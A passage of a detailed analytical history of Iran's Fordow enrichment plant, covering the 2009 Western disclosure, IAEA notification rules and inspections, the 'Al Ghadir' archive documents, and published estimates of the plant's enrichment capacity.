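The same official said that the United States had information "from the very beginning" that Iran intended to build a secret centrifuge plant, but had waited until "the actual construction caught up with that intent". A spy or an intercepted message can reveal a plan early, but the report may be false, and a government can seldom publish it without exposing the source. Equipment at the site is harder to explain away, but it arrives late in the project.

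This makes the modified Code 3.1 hard to enforce with intelligence. Early on, a secret report may be the only evidence that a state has decided to build. By the time outsiders can see the equipment, the state may be close to even the old 180-day deadline.

The Americans relied mainly on the plant's size to judge whether Iran wanted it for weapons. Natanz was meant to hold 54,000 centrifuges to fuel one power station, at Bushehr. In 2009 about 4,000 machines there were producing roughly 2 kg of low-enriched uranium a day. At that rate, a plant with 3,000 machines would make about 550 kg a year, while a large power reactor needs around 20 tonnes. The same 3,000 machines could make enough highly enriched uranium for about one weapon a year, according to the US government's question-and-answer paper.

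According to the paper, Iran could also use a plant of this size for centrifuge research. Intelligence officials told the Post in October that they had ruled this out because Iran already had two research sites running well below capacity. They admitted that they had no "smoking-gun" evidence of a plan to make bomb-grade uranium. The plant was too small to supply power stations, but its size alone did not prove that Iran meant to build a bomb.

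### Why the three governments waited

According to the American question-and-answer paper, the main reason for the delay was that the United States had "always intended to disclose this site with the strongest possible case", and it took time to reach a firm judgment with its partners. Robert Gates, the defense secretary, also said on television that the government had waited partly "to ensure that our conclusions about its purpose were right" (Gilmore 2009, *Gates*).

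This caution was understandable after Iraq. In 2002 the United States published intelligence on Iraqi weapons of mass destruction to support the case for war, and after the invasion it found no such weapons. If it had accused Iran over a tunnel that turned out to hold missiles, it would have damaged its credibility again and made a later, true accusation harder to believe. Early exposure would also have let Iran say the tunnels were a military shelter, leaving the IAEA little basis for demanding to look inside.

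There was also a diplomatic reason to wait. The Obama administration had offered Iran direct talks, and a Western diplomat told the Guardian that an announcement would have brought accusations of "torpedoing the process". According to Time, the Europeans wanted to expose the plant at once, but the Americans held back.

A reporter at the White House briefing raised the main objection to the delay, that a nuclear facility is harder to get rid of once it is built. The delay also meant that IAEA inspectors missed most of the construction, when their visits are most useful. In March 2009, the Board heard the Legal Adviser's opinion without knowing of a case that would have been a much harder test of it. When the American ambassador warned of "future breaches" that month, the United States had already been watching a suspected breach for years.

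Waiting gave the three governments a case that Iran could not easily dismiss, and time to study both the plant and the workshops that supplied it. Iran enriched no uranium at Fordow in the meantime. The governments could wait because they believed that start-up was still months away. If they had been wrong, or had lost track of the work inside, Iran could have begun enriching with no inspectors present.

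### The 2007 Estimate

Fordow also raised questions about what US intelligence agencies had told the public two years earlier. A National Intelligence Estimate is their most authoritative written judgment. The published findings of the November 2007 Estimate on Iran, reproduced in *CIA Support to Policymakers* (Treverton, 2013), open with the judgment that Iran "halted its nuclear weapons program" in the fall of 2003. President George W. Bush called that language "eye-popping", and support for new sanctions faded.

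A footnote in the Estimate defines the program as weapon design work and covert uranium conversion and enrichment, excluding the enrichment Iran had declared. The agencies judged that Iran would probably use secret facilities to make uranium for a weapon. They also judged that its earlier covert conversion and enrichment work had probably stopped in 2003 and "probably had not been restarted through at least mid-2007". By "probably" they meant only a better than even chance. The Estimate took account of intelligence available up to 31 October 2007.

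This last judgment looks wrong if Iran was building a secret enrichment plant before March 2007, as American officials said in 2009. A writer in the Washington Examiner called the whole Estimate "flat wrong" on the day of the Pittsburgh announcement. Two former senior officials told the Washington Post more cautiously that the discovery had undermined the assumption that Iran had given up secret enrichment.

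Crail reported in *Secret Iranian Enrichment Facility Revealed* that the US government still maintained that Iran had halted its weapons program in 2003 and that the information on Qom did not "in and of itself" contradict the Estimate. Treverton found that senior officials were still repeating the Estimate's main findings in early 2012.

The government did not explain how the two positions were consistent. Michael Hayden, who was CIA director in 2007, later offered a possible explanation. He told The Washington Times (2015) that the Estimate referred to work on the weapon itself and to "whatever secret enrichment was being done at military facilities". Since Iran's civilian agency was in charge of Fordow, the plant could fall outside that description, even though it stood on a Revolutionary Guard base. But the footnote covers secret "enrichment-related work" without mentioning who runs it,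 and building a hidden centrifuge plant seems a clear example. The finding that Iran had stopped designing a warhead could still be correct despite the discovery of Fordow, but the judgment about covert enrichment is much harder to defend unless work on the plant began after mid-2007.

### Porter's argument about the start of construction

In *NIE Reveals Qom Facility Followed 2007 Bush Threats*, published by IPS in October 2009, the journalist and historian Gareth Porter used the 2007 National Intelligence Estimate as evidence against the American claim that construction had begun before March 2007. He reasoned that if the intelligence agencies judged that covert enrichment had probably not restarted, they had no evidence of a secret plant. An unnamed intelligence source told him that the full, classified text did not mention any evidence of a second enrichment site, although the agencies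 had the tunnels under constant surveillance.

Porter added that an official at the White House briefing had conceded the agencies saw construction consistent with an enrichment plant only in early 2009. All this matched the account of Ali Akbar Salehi, the new head of Iran's atomic energy organization, who said the organization had taken over a military ammunition dump in 2008 and started work then. By Porter's dates, Iran had already stopped applying the modified rule when it began to build.

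The argument is weak because it assumes that American analysts knew what Iran was doing in 2007. They could have watched workers digging at Qom that year without recognizing the purpose, and would then have had no reason to list the site as an enrichment plant. The New York Times reported that the classified text listed more than a dozen suspect locations, but officials would not say whether Qom was one of them.

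Porter also read too much into the briefing. In the transcript, the official says the case had become very strong "within the last few months", which describes when the Americans became confident. Officials at the same session repeatedly placed the start of the work before March 2007. Salehi had an obvious interest in a late date. According to Iran Watch's *Clandestine Uranium Enrichment Site Exposed* (2009), the IAEA later reported construction at the site between 2002 and 2004 and again from 2006, though the early digging might have had another purpose.

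Porter's argument is stronger against the official's statement that the United States had known Iran's intention "from the very beginning". If the agencies had good evidence of that intention by October 2007, they were unlikely to have judged that covert enrichment had probably not restarted. Either the evidence reached them later, as the reports of breakthroughs in 2008 suggest, or they did not trust it at first. The United States could have learned later that the project was older, but it published no proof of this in September 2009. The start date mattered to its legal case because officials argued that if construction had begun before March 2007, Iran had broken the rule whichever version applied afterwards.

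### Preparing the joint briefing

President Barack Obama had learned of the site before taking office. According to the New York Times, he told aides in April 2009 that if the United States entered talks with Iran, he wanted the facts about the site brought up early. In late July he asked for a detailed presentation, which American intelligence officials were to prepare in secret with their British and French counterparts. According to the question-and-answer paper, it was due in the third week of September, when world leaders would gather for the UN General Assembly.

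The officials planned for the possibility that Iran would refuse to negotiate, that the information would leak, or that Iran would disclose the plant itself. An official told the Washington Post that if talks went ahead, the United States would present the evidence to the Iranians directly. Panetta told Time that Israeli intelligence had also helped with the presentation. Russia and China, which would be at the same talks, had not yet received the intelligence.

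White House officials said that, besides the tunnels, the presentation covered the facilities making materials and equipment for the plant, and how and why Iran had decided to build it. The IAEA would need this information to investigate whether Fordow was part of a larger hidden program. To apply the modified Code 3.1, the agency would also need the information about Iran's decision to build the plant.

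American officials came to believe that Iran knew the plant had been discovered. The New York Times dated this to late spring and the Washington Post to early September, about the time Iran agreed to meet the six powers on 1 October. The White House said that one reason for preparing the briefing was that Iran might declare the plant first. On the weekend of 19 and 20 September, American officials had still not decided when to use the briefing.

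## The disclosure of September 2009

On Monday 21 September, Iran told ElBaradei by letter that it was building a second enrichment plant. The letter prompted the United States, Britain and France to make their accusation public by that Friday.

### Iran's letter

*Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2009), an IAEA report to the Board that November, quotes Iran as invoking its "sovereign right of safeguarding … sensitive nuclear facilities" and writing that it had "decided to construct a new pilot fuel enrichment plant (up to 5% enrichment)". Iran also mentioned "passive defense systems", which protect sites by methods such as burying or dispersing equipment. It said the infrastructure was in place and construction was under way. According to Ynetnews' *IAEA confirms Iran building 2nd enrichment plant*, the IAEA understood from Iran that no nuclear material had entered the plant.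 Iran said more information would follow "in an appropriate and due time".

The passages that the IAEA released contain no location, capacity, start date or opening date, and an American official complained of "almost no detail". The phrase "has decided to construct" also left unclear whether Iran had made the decision the week before or years before, and under the modified Code 3.1 that date determines when notice was due. The word "pilot" was questionable too, because Iran had planned about 1,000 centrifuges for its pilot plant at Natanz and was building this one for about 3,000.

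Iran presented the notice as a gesture of cooperation, not a legal duty. The next day it sent the information on the Darkhovin reactor that the IAEA had requested in 2007, and it presented that as a gesture of cooperation too.

### Three days of briefings

On Tuesday evening, about a day after receiving the letter, IAEA officials told two of Obama's senior advisers about it in New York, where leaders had gathered for the UN General Assembly. Iran had complained in 2007 that the IAEA did not keep its information confidential. Five of Obama's advisers argued until the early hours over what to do, in a room at the Waldorf-Astoria hotel, according to a New York Times article that the USAF Counterproliferation Center reprinted. European officials wanted Obama to accuse Iran on Thursday morning, when he was to chair the Security Council. The White House preferred to wait because it needed time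 to brief its allies and the IAEA, and because Obama did not want to distract from a nonproliferation resolution he was putting to the Council.

Obama told the Russian president, Dmitry Medvedev, about the plant when they met on Wednesday. He had not raised it with China's president, Hu Jintao, at their earlier meeting, so a White House adviser informed Chinese officials. During Thursday's Council session, Obama's national security adviser, General James Jones, took his Russian counterpart out of the chamber to say that the United States would disclose the plant publicly, and then sent for his Chinese counterpart. Russia and China received detailed intelligence on Thursday, according to the Washington Post, or on Friday, according to officials at the White House briefing.

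The three intelligence services gave the IAEA their joint presentation in Vienna on the afternoon of Thursday, 24 September. ElBaradei heard about the intelligence that day from Robert Einhorn, the State Department's adviser on nonproliferation. In his memoir, cited in Porter's *Clinton Revives Dubious Charge of Covert Iranian Nuclear Site*, ElBaradei recalled demanding to know why nobody had told him before Iran's letter came. Einhorn answered that the United States "had not been sure of the nature of the facility". This is hard to reconcile with the American claim of "high confidence" since early 2009, unless the agencies became sure only shortly before the letter or Einhorn was making a diplomatic excuse for a delay that had other reasons as well.

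### The statements in Pittsburgh

Obama, the French president Nicolas Sarkozy and the British prime minister Gordon Brown made statements on Friday morning, which the White House published as *Obama, Sarkozy, and Brown on Iranian Nuclear Facility* (2009). Obama accused Iran of having spent several years building a covert plant whose "size and configuration" were "inconsistent with a peaceful program". He called for an immediate IAEA investigation but did not use the word "sanctions". Sarkozy used it and gave Iran until December to change course. Brown spoke of "the serial deception of many years" and said Britain was ready for "further and more stringent sanctions". The German chancellor, Angela Merkel, was absent but associated herself with Obama's remarks.

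At the background briefing that followed, officials accused Iran of violating Security Council orders and of breaking its duty to give early notice of the plant. Since 2006 the Council had ordered Iran to suspend all work related to enrichment, so a new enrichment plant defied the Council no matter when Iran reported it.

The officials gave inconsistent accounts of when Iran had to declare a facility. One said that Iran had to declare facilities "as soon as they begin construction", but later cited both the decision and the start of work, saying "as soon as they make a decision, as soon as they begin construction". A colleague referred only to the time of the decision, as did the US government's question-and-answer paper. Under the modified Code 3.1, the duty to declare arises when a government decides to construct a facility or to authorize its construction, not when work starts. The difference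 did not weaken the American argument that Iran was bound by the code when it started building, since if Iran was building before March 2007, it had also decided to build before then. But it affects how late Iran's declaration was, because the decision may have come long before construction began.

One official also said, incorrectly, that the rule applied to every country with a comprehensive safeguards agreement. The IAEA's Legal Adviser had noted in March that many states with small-quantities protocols were not yet bound by such a rule. Asked whether Iran had committed a violation, the official replied, "I think it clearly is." The U.S. government's question-and-answer paper was more careful, referring to "clear concerns" and leaving it to the IAEA to determine whether there had been a violation.

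### Iran's reply and ElBaradei's judgment

Mahmoud Ahmadinejad, Iran's president, told reporters in New York the same day, "What we did was completely legal." He argued that states had to inform the IAEA six months before feeding gas into an enrichment plant. Iran had done so 18 months ahead, which he said "should be appreciated, not condemned", Crail reported. He also told Time, in an interview quoted by KPBS (2009), "We have no secrecy." Salehi, the head of Iran's atomic energy organization, said the next day that inspectors could visit.

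On Ahmadinejad's schedule, uranium would arrive in about March 2011. The 180-day deadline in the 1976 text would then fall in September 2010, a year after Iran sent its letter. An American official at the briefing thought the plant was "at least a few months, perhaps more" from being able to operate. If Iran had brought in uranium as early as January 2010, notice would have been due in July 2009 even under the 1976 text, two months before the letter. Inspectors found no centrifuges in the plant in October 2009, which fits Iran's schedule better.

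Iran also pointed to the IAEA's response as evidence of good faith. In Iran Watch's *Statement on Fardoo Nuclear Facility* (2009), an unnamed Iranian source quoted a letter of 25 September in which the IAEA thanked Iran for the information. Besides this courtesy, the IAEA asked in its reply for a detailed Design Information Questionnaire, the date Iran planned to bring in nuclear material, and access to the site as soon as possible.

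ElBaradei rejected Iran's legal position in an interview with the Indian channel CNN-IBN, published on 30 September. He said that Iran should have told the IAEA about the plant on the day it decided to build it (UPI, 2009), and that it was on "the wrong side of the law". He was less interested in the legal question in an interview with The Hindu during the same visit to India. Varadarajan (2009), in *The ElBaradei interview*, said to him that the IAEA's own Legal Adviser had acknowledged a gray area. ElBaradei called the Subsidiary Arrangements "a technical requirement" and said it mattered more that Iran had "lost on confidence".

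### Why Iran wrote when it did

American officials said Iran sent the letter because it knew it had been found out. One told reporters in Pittsburgh that the United States had "learned that the Iranians learned" that the plant was no longer secret. When a reporter later asked what had prompted the letter, the official softened this to "we believe" and declined to speculate about Iran's motives. Nobody at the briefing would explain how Iran had found out. Merkel repeated the explanation that day without qualification, according to Iran Watch's *German Chancellor Angela Merkel Comments on Iranian Uranium Enrichment Plant* (2009).

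Critics of the American account point to the question-and-answer paper. In a part that the intelligence agencies had drafted, the answer to why Iran revealed the plant at that time is "We do not know." Porter argued that this contradicted the briefing, although the agencies could have had signs that Iran suspected a leak without knowing why it chose that Monday. Still, the officials in Pittsburgh told reporters more than the agencies had been willing to put in writing. Greg Thielmann, a former State Department intelligence official who was on the staff of the Senate intelligence committee in 2009, told Porter that the evidence was "all circumstantial". He said analysts were suspicious of the letter partly because it looked hurried.

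Porter had offered another explanation within days of the announcement, in Global Issues' *POLITICS*. He argued that Iran had never meant to hide the plant from the IAEA permanently and had revealed it to gain bargaining power in the talks due on 1 October. He noted that on 14 September, the day Iran's acceptance of the talks was announced, Salehi had warned against attacks on Iran's nuclear sites. The Iranian newspaper Kayhan called the plant "a winning card". Porter added that Iran knew American satellites could photograph the mountain.

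None of this is strong evidence of a plan. Kayhan could only have printed its comment after the plant was public, when Iran had good reason to present the disclosure favorably. And a government that expects satellites to photograph its tunnels may still hope that nobody will work out what they are for. Porter also argued that the United States had not briefed the IAEA earlier because it was unsure what the site was, which may be true but doesn't show what Iran believed.

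Iran said that it had disclosed the plant voluntarily and before its deadline. Its schedule supports the claim about the deadline, if the 1976 text applied, but does not explain why it disclosed the plant in September 2009. According to ElBaradei, Iran said it had wanted a backup plant in case of attack and could not reveal it sooner. Yet Iran was still warning of attacks when it disclosed the plant, so something else must have changed. Perhaps the tunnels were by then complete enough to protect the plant without secrecy. Iran's public account was also unreliable on dates. The unnamed source said in early October that construction had begun about a year before, but later that month Iran told the IAEA that it had begun in the second half of 2007.

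ElBaradei told Varadarajan that he did not know what had prompted the letter. Iran most likely sent it because the plant was no longer secret, though the published case for this is inferred from timing and from assurances that officials did not explain. This explanation is compatible with Porter's emphasis on the talks, since a government that suspected discovery would want to declare the plant before meeting the countries that had found it. The letter about Darkhovin supports this reading because it dealt with an overdue request before the talks.

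### What the three governments lost and gained

The United States had planned to reveal the plant "early in any dialogue process", according to its question-and-answer paper, and Fox News reported that it had meant to confront Iran later in the year. Because of Iran's letter, the Americans lost the chance to present the evidence to Iranian negotiators before Iran declared the plant, and had to arrange briefings for the IAEA, Russia and China within days. A senior Iranian official also used the letter as a defense, telling Reuters that Iran would not have informed the IAEA if the plant had been covert. Without the letter, the three governments could have accused Iran of hiding the plant altogether, but much of the argument was instead about whether Iran had declared it too late.

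In return they got Iran's written confirmation that it was building an enrichment plant, so other governments no longer had to rely on American intelligence for that fact. Medvedev began his criticism with the letter, saying in *Statement by President Dmitry Medvedev on Iran* (2009) that the Iranian authorities had "admitted" building the plant. Because Iran had declared the facility, the IAEA could also ask for design information and a visit without first demanding a special inspection based on foreign intelligence.

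The three governments still needed their own evidence to show that the plant was years old and to challenge Iran's account of its purpose, but the letter probably helped them more than it hurt. One American official told the New York Times that people had kept asking where the administration's leverage was, and "now we just got that leverage".

### Geneva, Tehran and the threat of sanctions

The administration hoped to use this leverage on Russia and China, which could veto sanctions in the Security Council. After Obama told him about the plant on 23 September, Medvedev said publicly that sanctions rarely worked but were "in some cases" inevitable. On Friday Moscow called the plant a violation of Security Council decisions. Another possible reason for Russia's shift was Obama's decision a week earlier to drop plans for missile defense bases in Poland and the Czech Republic, which Russia had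 opposed.

China's position changed less. Its foreign ministry had spoken against sanctions on Thursday, and after the announcement its officials urged Iran to cooperate with the IAEA and called for dialogue. China wanted to study the intelligence and see what inspectors found. It also had an economic reason for caution, because Iran supplied about 12 percent of its oil imports.

Over the weekend the United States increased its demands. Officials told the New York Times that Iran would have to open the site "within weeks", give inspectors access to the people and documents behind it, and return to the modified Code 3.1. Hillary Clinton, the secretary of state, threatened "crippling sanctions" if Iran did not agree by Thursday to inspections and a halt to the work. The officials admitted that Iran was unlikely to accept all the demands.

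Iran held talks with the five permanent members of the Security Council and Germany in Geneva on 1 October. William Burns, a senior American diplomat, also met Iran's negotiator, Saeed Jalili, alone for about 40 minutes, according to BASIC's *Iran update*. Javier Solana, the European Union's foreign policy chief, announced afterwards that Iran would cooperate "fully and immediately" with the IAEA on the plant. In his statement, published by Iran Watch, he said he expected a visit to the plant within a couple of weeks and a second round of talks before the end of October. Iran also agreed in principle to send much of its enriched uranium abroad for processing into fuel for a research reactor in Tehran, which would have reduced the stock it could enrich further for weapons.

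ElBaradei flew to Tehran and on 4 October agreed with Iranian officials that inspectors would visit on 25 October. The IAEA (2009) announced the date in a notice that gave 24 September as the day Iran declared the plant. This was apparently a mistake, since the agency's spokesman and its November report both dated Iran's letter to 21 September.

The disclosure had strengthened the case for sanctions, but Iran's promise of access removed the immediate reason to impose them. The JC's *Iran nuclear deal agreed in Geneva* reported that the six powers would impose no sanctions while they negotiated the details. A reporter in Pittsburgh had already asked whether Iran could use inspections to slow the process down, and the officials had avoided a direct answer. New Paradigms Forum's *Not Too Impressive an Improvisation* (2009) criticized the result as part of a pattern in which Iran calmed other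 governments by declaring secret sites that those governments had already found. Natanz supports that criticism, because Iran opened the plant to inspectors in 2003 but kept it and went on expanding it. American officials argued that inspections were still a gain because Iran could no longer use Fordow to make weapons material in secret.

Iran kept building at Fordow although Security Council resolutions required it to stop, and in November it still refused to apply the modified Code 3.1. On 27 November the IAEA's Board passed a resolution criticizing the plant's construction and Iran's late notice of it, and the United Nations (2009) circulated the resolution to the Security Council. Three days later Xinhua's *Russia voices concern over Iran's plans to expand atomic program* (2009) quoted a Russian foreign ministry source who hoped Iran would draw the right conclusions from the resolution.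 By then Iran had announced plans for ten more enrichment plants.

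## What inspections and later documents showed about the plant's dates and purpose

IAEA inspectors first entered the plant in late October 2009. They could check what Iran was building there, but Iran denied them access to the records and people they needed to establish when it had decided to build the plant and for what purpose.

### The first inspection

Iran sent the IAEA a preliminary Design Information Questionnaire on 18 October. Officials from both sides reviewed it in Tehran on 25 October and again on 28 October, when Iran handed over a revised version. Inspectors were at the site on 26 and 27 October. According to the IAEA's November 2009 report, Iran let them into every area. The inspectors photographed the cascade piping and other equipment, took samples to test for traces of uranium, and assessed the plant's layout and capacity.

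The tunnels had space for 16 cascades totaling about 3,000 centrifuges. Construction was well advanced, but the plant had no centrifuges yet. Workers had installed the mounting pads, gas and water pipes, electrical cables, and the tanks and cold traps that handle the gas, but had not connected them. Iran said it planned to install only the IR-1, its version of the old P-1 design, though it could refit the plant for newer models. Some of the equipment had come from Natanz, where Iran also intended to assemble the centrifuges.

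Iran said that no nuclear material had entered Fordow, and the samples gave little reason to doubt it. The IAEA's February 2010 report mentions a few particles of depleted uranium, the waste left after enrichment, on two tanks. They resembled particles found at Natanz, and Iran said the tanks had come from that site. Inspectors went back about once a month, and on 26 May 2010 the plant still had no centrifuges. This fits Iran's plan to start the plant in 2011, although the exposure may have slowed the work.

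The inspectors confirmed that the plant matched the description in Iran's questionnaire. It also matched the detailed design that several member states had given the IAEA. The second match is more informative because Iran knew that inspectors were about to check its description, while the governments had to get theirs from intelligence. The governments evidently had good sources on the project, which makes their claims about its dates more credible, though those sources could have known the plant's layout and still been wrong about when design work began.

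### Evidence on when the project began

In a letter of 28 October 2009, Iran wrote that it had decided to set up "contingency centers" for various organizations as threats of attack increased. Iran said its Atomic Energy Organization had asked the Passive Defence Organization, which protects important sites, for one of these centers so that bombing Natanz would not stop enrichment. By Iran's account, the Atomic Energy Organization received Fordow, one of several sites already "constructed and prepared", in the second half of 2007 and started building the plant then.

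The letter gives dates for the allocation of the site and the start of construction, but not for the decision to build the plant. By Iran's account, its atomic energy officials already wanted a backup enrichment plant when they asked for a site. They could have made that request anywhere from a few weeks to more than a year before the allocation.

On 6 November the IAEA asked Iran when it had decided to build a third enrichment plant, after the two at Natanz. Iran answered on 2 December that it had at first regarded the location as a general area for "contingency shelters" with various uses, and that it had selected the site for the plant in the second half of 2007. Two weeks later the IAEA replied that this did not fully answer its questions, and asked again for the date of the decision.

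The IAEA's main evidence was commercial satellite images, which showed construction at the site between 2002 and 2004 and again from 2006 onward. Iran did not deny this pre-2007 work, since it said it had taken over an existing shelter. The Institute for Science and International Security judged that construction of the plant itself began between 10 June 2006 and 17 June 2007, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a nonprofit group in Washington. That range leaves open whether construction began before or after Iran returned to the 1976 rule in March 2007.

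Member states told the IAEA that design work on the plant had begun in 2006. If true, this is the best evidence of Iran's intentions, because an ammunition store would not need cascade halls. But the IAEA did not publish the underlying material, and the governments known to have briefed it were the ones accusing Iran. A government can also commission a design before deciding to build. Design work in 2006 would make it likely that Iran decided to build the plant before March 2007, but it would not show exactly when.

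Barzashka and Oelrich (2009) foresaw Iran's defense in *Waiting for Answers on Fordo*, published while the IAEA team was still in Tehran. The two analysts, from the Federation of American Scientists, a Washington research organization, suggested that Iran might claim it had only been digging a hole in a mountain and had decided much later to put centrifuges there. They also found that the website of Fordow, the village that Iran named the plant after, gave 2006 as the year construction began. But they did not think the website very trustworthy, and it put the plant on the wrong side of Qom.

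The IAEA was expected to settle the questions about the plant's dates and purpose through documents and interviews. It asked to meet the project manager and the designers, and to see the original engineering drawings. Later it asked for access to the companies involved. According to the IAEA's May 2010 report, Iran replied in February that the agency was "not mandated to raise any question beyond the Safeguards Agreement". The IAEA answered that its questions were within the agreement.

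Iran may have had reasons for refusing other than to hide a false chronology. It held that it did not yet owe the IAEA much information, and it may have feared for its engineers' safety. But drawings and contracts dated late 2007 would have strongly supported its account, and it offered none, so its refusal is some evidence against that account. *The Fordow Enrichment Plant, aka Al Ghadir* (Albright, Pabian and Stricker, 2019) reports that the IAEA and Iran never agreed on a start date.

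### Iran's changing declarations of purpose

Between October 2009 and early 2012, Iran gave the IAEA four descriptions of Fordow's purpose, which Albright and colleagues compiled from the agency's reports.

| Declaration | Stated use of the plant |
|---|---|
| October 2009 | 16 cascades enriching uranium to no more than 5 percent, as a backup for Natanz |
| September 2010 | Eight cascades enriching to less than 5 percent in one hall, and research on advanced centrifuges in the other |
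| June 2011 | Eight cascades enriching to as much as 20 percent in one hall, with the use of the other undecided |
| By early 2012 | Production of both 3.5 percent and 19.75 percent uranium |

Albright and colleagues concluded that Iran was struggling to find a civilian reason for a plant it had never intended for civilian use. At least the third declaration has a less suspicious explanation. In February 2010, when the fuel exchange discussed in Geneva had still not taken place, Iran began enriching uranium to nearly 20 percent at Natanz, saying it needed fuel for the Tehran research reactor. Moving this work to Fordow, under a mountain, made sense for a government that feared air strikes. By early 2014, 696 of the roughly 2,700 centrifuges installed at Fordow were making near-20 percent uranium, in four cascades.

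However, fueling the research reactor explains only some of that production. In *Performance of the IR-1 Centrifuge at Natanz* (October 2011), Albright and Walrond judged that Iran already had more than enough 19.75 percent uranium for the reactor. In any case, Iran made all four declarations after the plant had been exposed, so they are better evidence of how it adapted the project than of what it originally wanted.

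### The "Al Ghadir" documents

In early 2018, Israel seized a large collection of documents, now known as the nuclear archive, in Tehran. They concern the Amad Plan, a secret program to build five nuclear weapons. Iran wound down or reorganized the program in 2003, the same year the 2007 American Estimate gave for the halt. In May 2018, Albright and Pabian's *It Fits! Qom Site Layout* matched a tunnel drawing from the archive to Fordow. The Institute for Science and International Security published their full study with Andrea Stricker in March 2019. *Summary of Report* (2019), published that April by the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, an institute that takes a hard line on Iran, is a shorter version of the same study and not independent confirmation.

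One photograph from the archive shows buildings at a site labeled "Al Ghadir", with a project number from the Amad Plan's centrifuge work. Albright and colleagues identified them as Fordow's support buildings and dated the picture to 2004 or earlier. Plans of the underground facility show a hall 250 meters long and 13 meters wide, with traps to absorb the blast from bombs dropped at the entrances. The tunnel entrances on the plans line up with those in satellite images.

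A table from 2002 gives September 2001 and March 2004 as the planned start and finish dates for the Amad Plan's enrichment plant. When the table was filled in, the plant was zero percent complete instead of the planned 10 percent. This fits well with the construction the IAEA saw in images from 2002 to 2004. The IAEA reported that construction about eight years before anyone outside Iran is known to have had the archive. Images from June 2004 and March 2005 also show almost no progress between those dates, as one would expect after Iran stopped or reorganized the program.

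Albright and colleagues based their conclusion about the plant's original purpose mainly on a draft agreement between the Atomic Energy Organization and the Defense Ministry. Under the draft, the ministry would take over enriching uranium "from 3% to over 90%", which is weapons grade. The draft is undated, but Israeli officials estimated that it was from 2001. Albright and colleagues inferred that the ministry would have done this enrichment at Al Ghadir.

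An early layout for the hall supports that inference. It shows 18 cascades in groups of six, six, four and two. Albright and colleagues estimated that these would hold about 3,000 centrifuges. In the method used by A. Q. Khan, the Pakistani engineer whose network supplied Iran, uranium passes through successive groups of cascades on its way to weapons grade. Later groups are smaller because less material is left to process. The layout resembles a version of this method that starts with low-enriched uranium. Albright and colleagues noted that the match was inexact and that the drawing was only one option from early in the planning. The plant Iran declared in 2009 had 16 cascades, without the final group of two.

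According to the archive, the plant was also planned to produce 45 kg of weapons-grade uranium hexafluoride a year, containing about 30 kg of uranium, enough for one or two weapons. Albright and colleagues relied for this figure on Israeli officials, who had briefed Albright in Tel Aviv. Israel had an obvious interest in the conclusion, and outsiders can check the figure less fully than they can check the published drawings.

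If the documents are genuine, Iran misled the IAEA when it described the site as a general area for shelters. They are weaker evidence of when the Atomic Energy Organization decided to build its own plant there. Albright and colleagues called Iran's 2007 date "deliberately false", but the archive covers an earlier military project and contains nothing about the site after 2003. The military handed the site over at some point, and Iran either continued the old project or made a new decision. The second half of 2007 could still be the correct date for the handover.

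Albright and colleagues argued that Iran was still building a plant for weapons-grade uranium in 2009, citing what inspectors had seen that October. One hall had piping suited to low-enriched uranium. In the other, they reported, workers were removing all the cascade piping and cutting away rock to enlarge the area where uranium enters the cascades. Iran told the inspectors that it had forgotten to paint the ceiling and needed bigger autoclaves, the ovens that turn solid uranium hexafluoride into gas.

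Several inspectors, including centrifuge experts, did not believe this, because Iran had already installed more than 8,000 centrifuges at Natanz. Operators keep highly enriched uranium in small containers because too much of it in one place can start a chain reaction, while a plant fed with natural or low-enriched uranium can use much larger ones. The inspectors suspected that the original feed area was small because Iran had planned to feed the plant uranium already enriched to 20 percent or more, and that Iran was now hurriedly converting the hall.

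This evidence is serious, but it became public only years later and fits poorly with the official record. In its November 2009 report, the IAEA did not mention workers removing pipes and confirmed that the plant matched Iran's design information. Albright and colleagues wrote that all the piping was gone by a second visit two weeks later, but the IAEA had scheduled its second visit for the end of November. ElBaradei told the New York Times at the time that the plant was "nothing to be worried about". He may not have heard the inspectors' suspicions, or he may have wanted to protect the talks.

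A cascade drawing, reportedly obtained by a member state and dated 2007, shows Fordow laid out for low-enriched uranium. Albright and colleagues suggested that Iran might have drawn it as a cover story or as an alternative in case the plant was discovered. Both are possible, but they had no direct evidence for either, and Iran's account explains the drawing more simply. The case that Fordow began as part of a weapons program is therefore much stronger than the case that Iran was still building it for that purpose when it wrote to the IAEA.

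### How much 3,000 centrifuges could produce

In 2009 the United States argued that Fordow was too small for power reactors and "the right size" for "a bomb or two a year". Barzashka and Oelrich replied that it was too small for either purpose. The disagreement is about how much enrichment an IR-1 centrifuge does in a year, how much uranium a bomb needs and what material Iran would start with.

Engineers measure enrichment in separative work units (SWU). The Federation of American Scientists' *Calculating Output of the New Iranian Uranium Enrichment Plant* compares a plant to a pump, which can raise a lot of water a little way or a little water a long way. The work needed is:

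work = P × V(p) + W × V(w) − F × V(f), where V(x) = (2x − 1) × ln(x / (1 − x))

P, W and F are the kilograms of product, waste and starting material, and p, w and f are the fractions of uranium-235 in each. Leaving more uranium-235 in the waste requires less work but more starting material.

The Federation of American Scientists assumed that the simplest kind of bomb would need 27.8 kg of uranium enriched to 90 percent. Producing that takes about 6,400 separative work units (SWU) from natural uranium, but only 1,328 from the 3.5 percent enriched uranium Iran was making at Natanz. In *Fordow's Nuclear Potential* (2009), Iran Watch assumed a more efficient design that uses 16 kg, which takes about 3,200 SWU from natural uranium or 840 from 3.5 percent enriched uranium. Barzashka defended the larger amount in *Calculating the Capacity of Fordow*, arguing that a lighter bomb takes longer to design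 and would almost certainly need a test.

Reactor fuel takes little enrichment work per kilogram, but it is needed in much larger quantities. *Uranium and Thorium Resources* gives a figure of 5.874 separative work units (SWU) per kilogram of 4 percent enriched fuel, so the roughly 20 tonnes that a large reactor uses in a year would take about 117,000 SWU.

Dividing these amounts by the yearly output of 3,000 machines gives the time needed. In each range below, the shorter time is for 16 kg and the longer for 27.8 kg.

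| SWU per machine per year | Basis | One bomb from natural uranium | One bomb from 3.5 percent uranium | One year of reactor fuel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.44 | Barzashka and Oelrich, for Natanz in 2008–2009 | 2.4 to 4.8 years | 8 to 12 months | 89 years |
| 0.74 | Albright and Walrond, for Natanz in summer 2011 | 1.4 to 2.9 years | 5 to 7 months | 53 years |
| 0.9 | Albright and Walrond, for Natanz in early 2010 | 1.2 to 2.4 years | 4 to 6 months | 44 years |
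| 1.5 | Albright and Brannan, upper estimate for Fordow | 0.7 to 1.4 years | 2 to 4 months | 26 years |

In Nuclear Engineering International, Barzashka and Oelrich gave their own time from natural uranium as "over 3.4 years". This is shorter than the table's 4.8 years because it corresponds to a plant that leaves more uranium-235 in its waste, as Natanz did.

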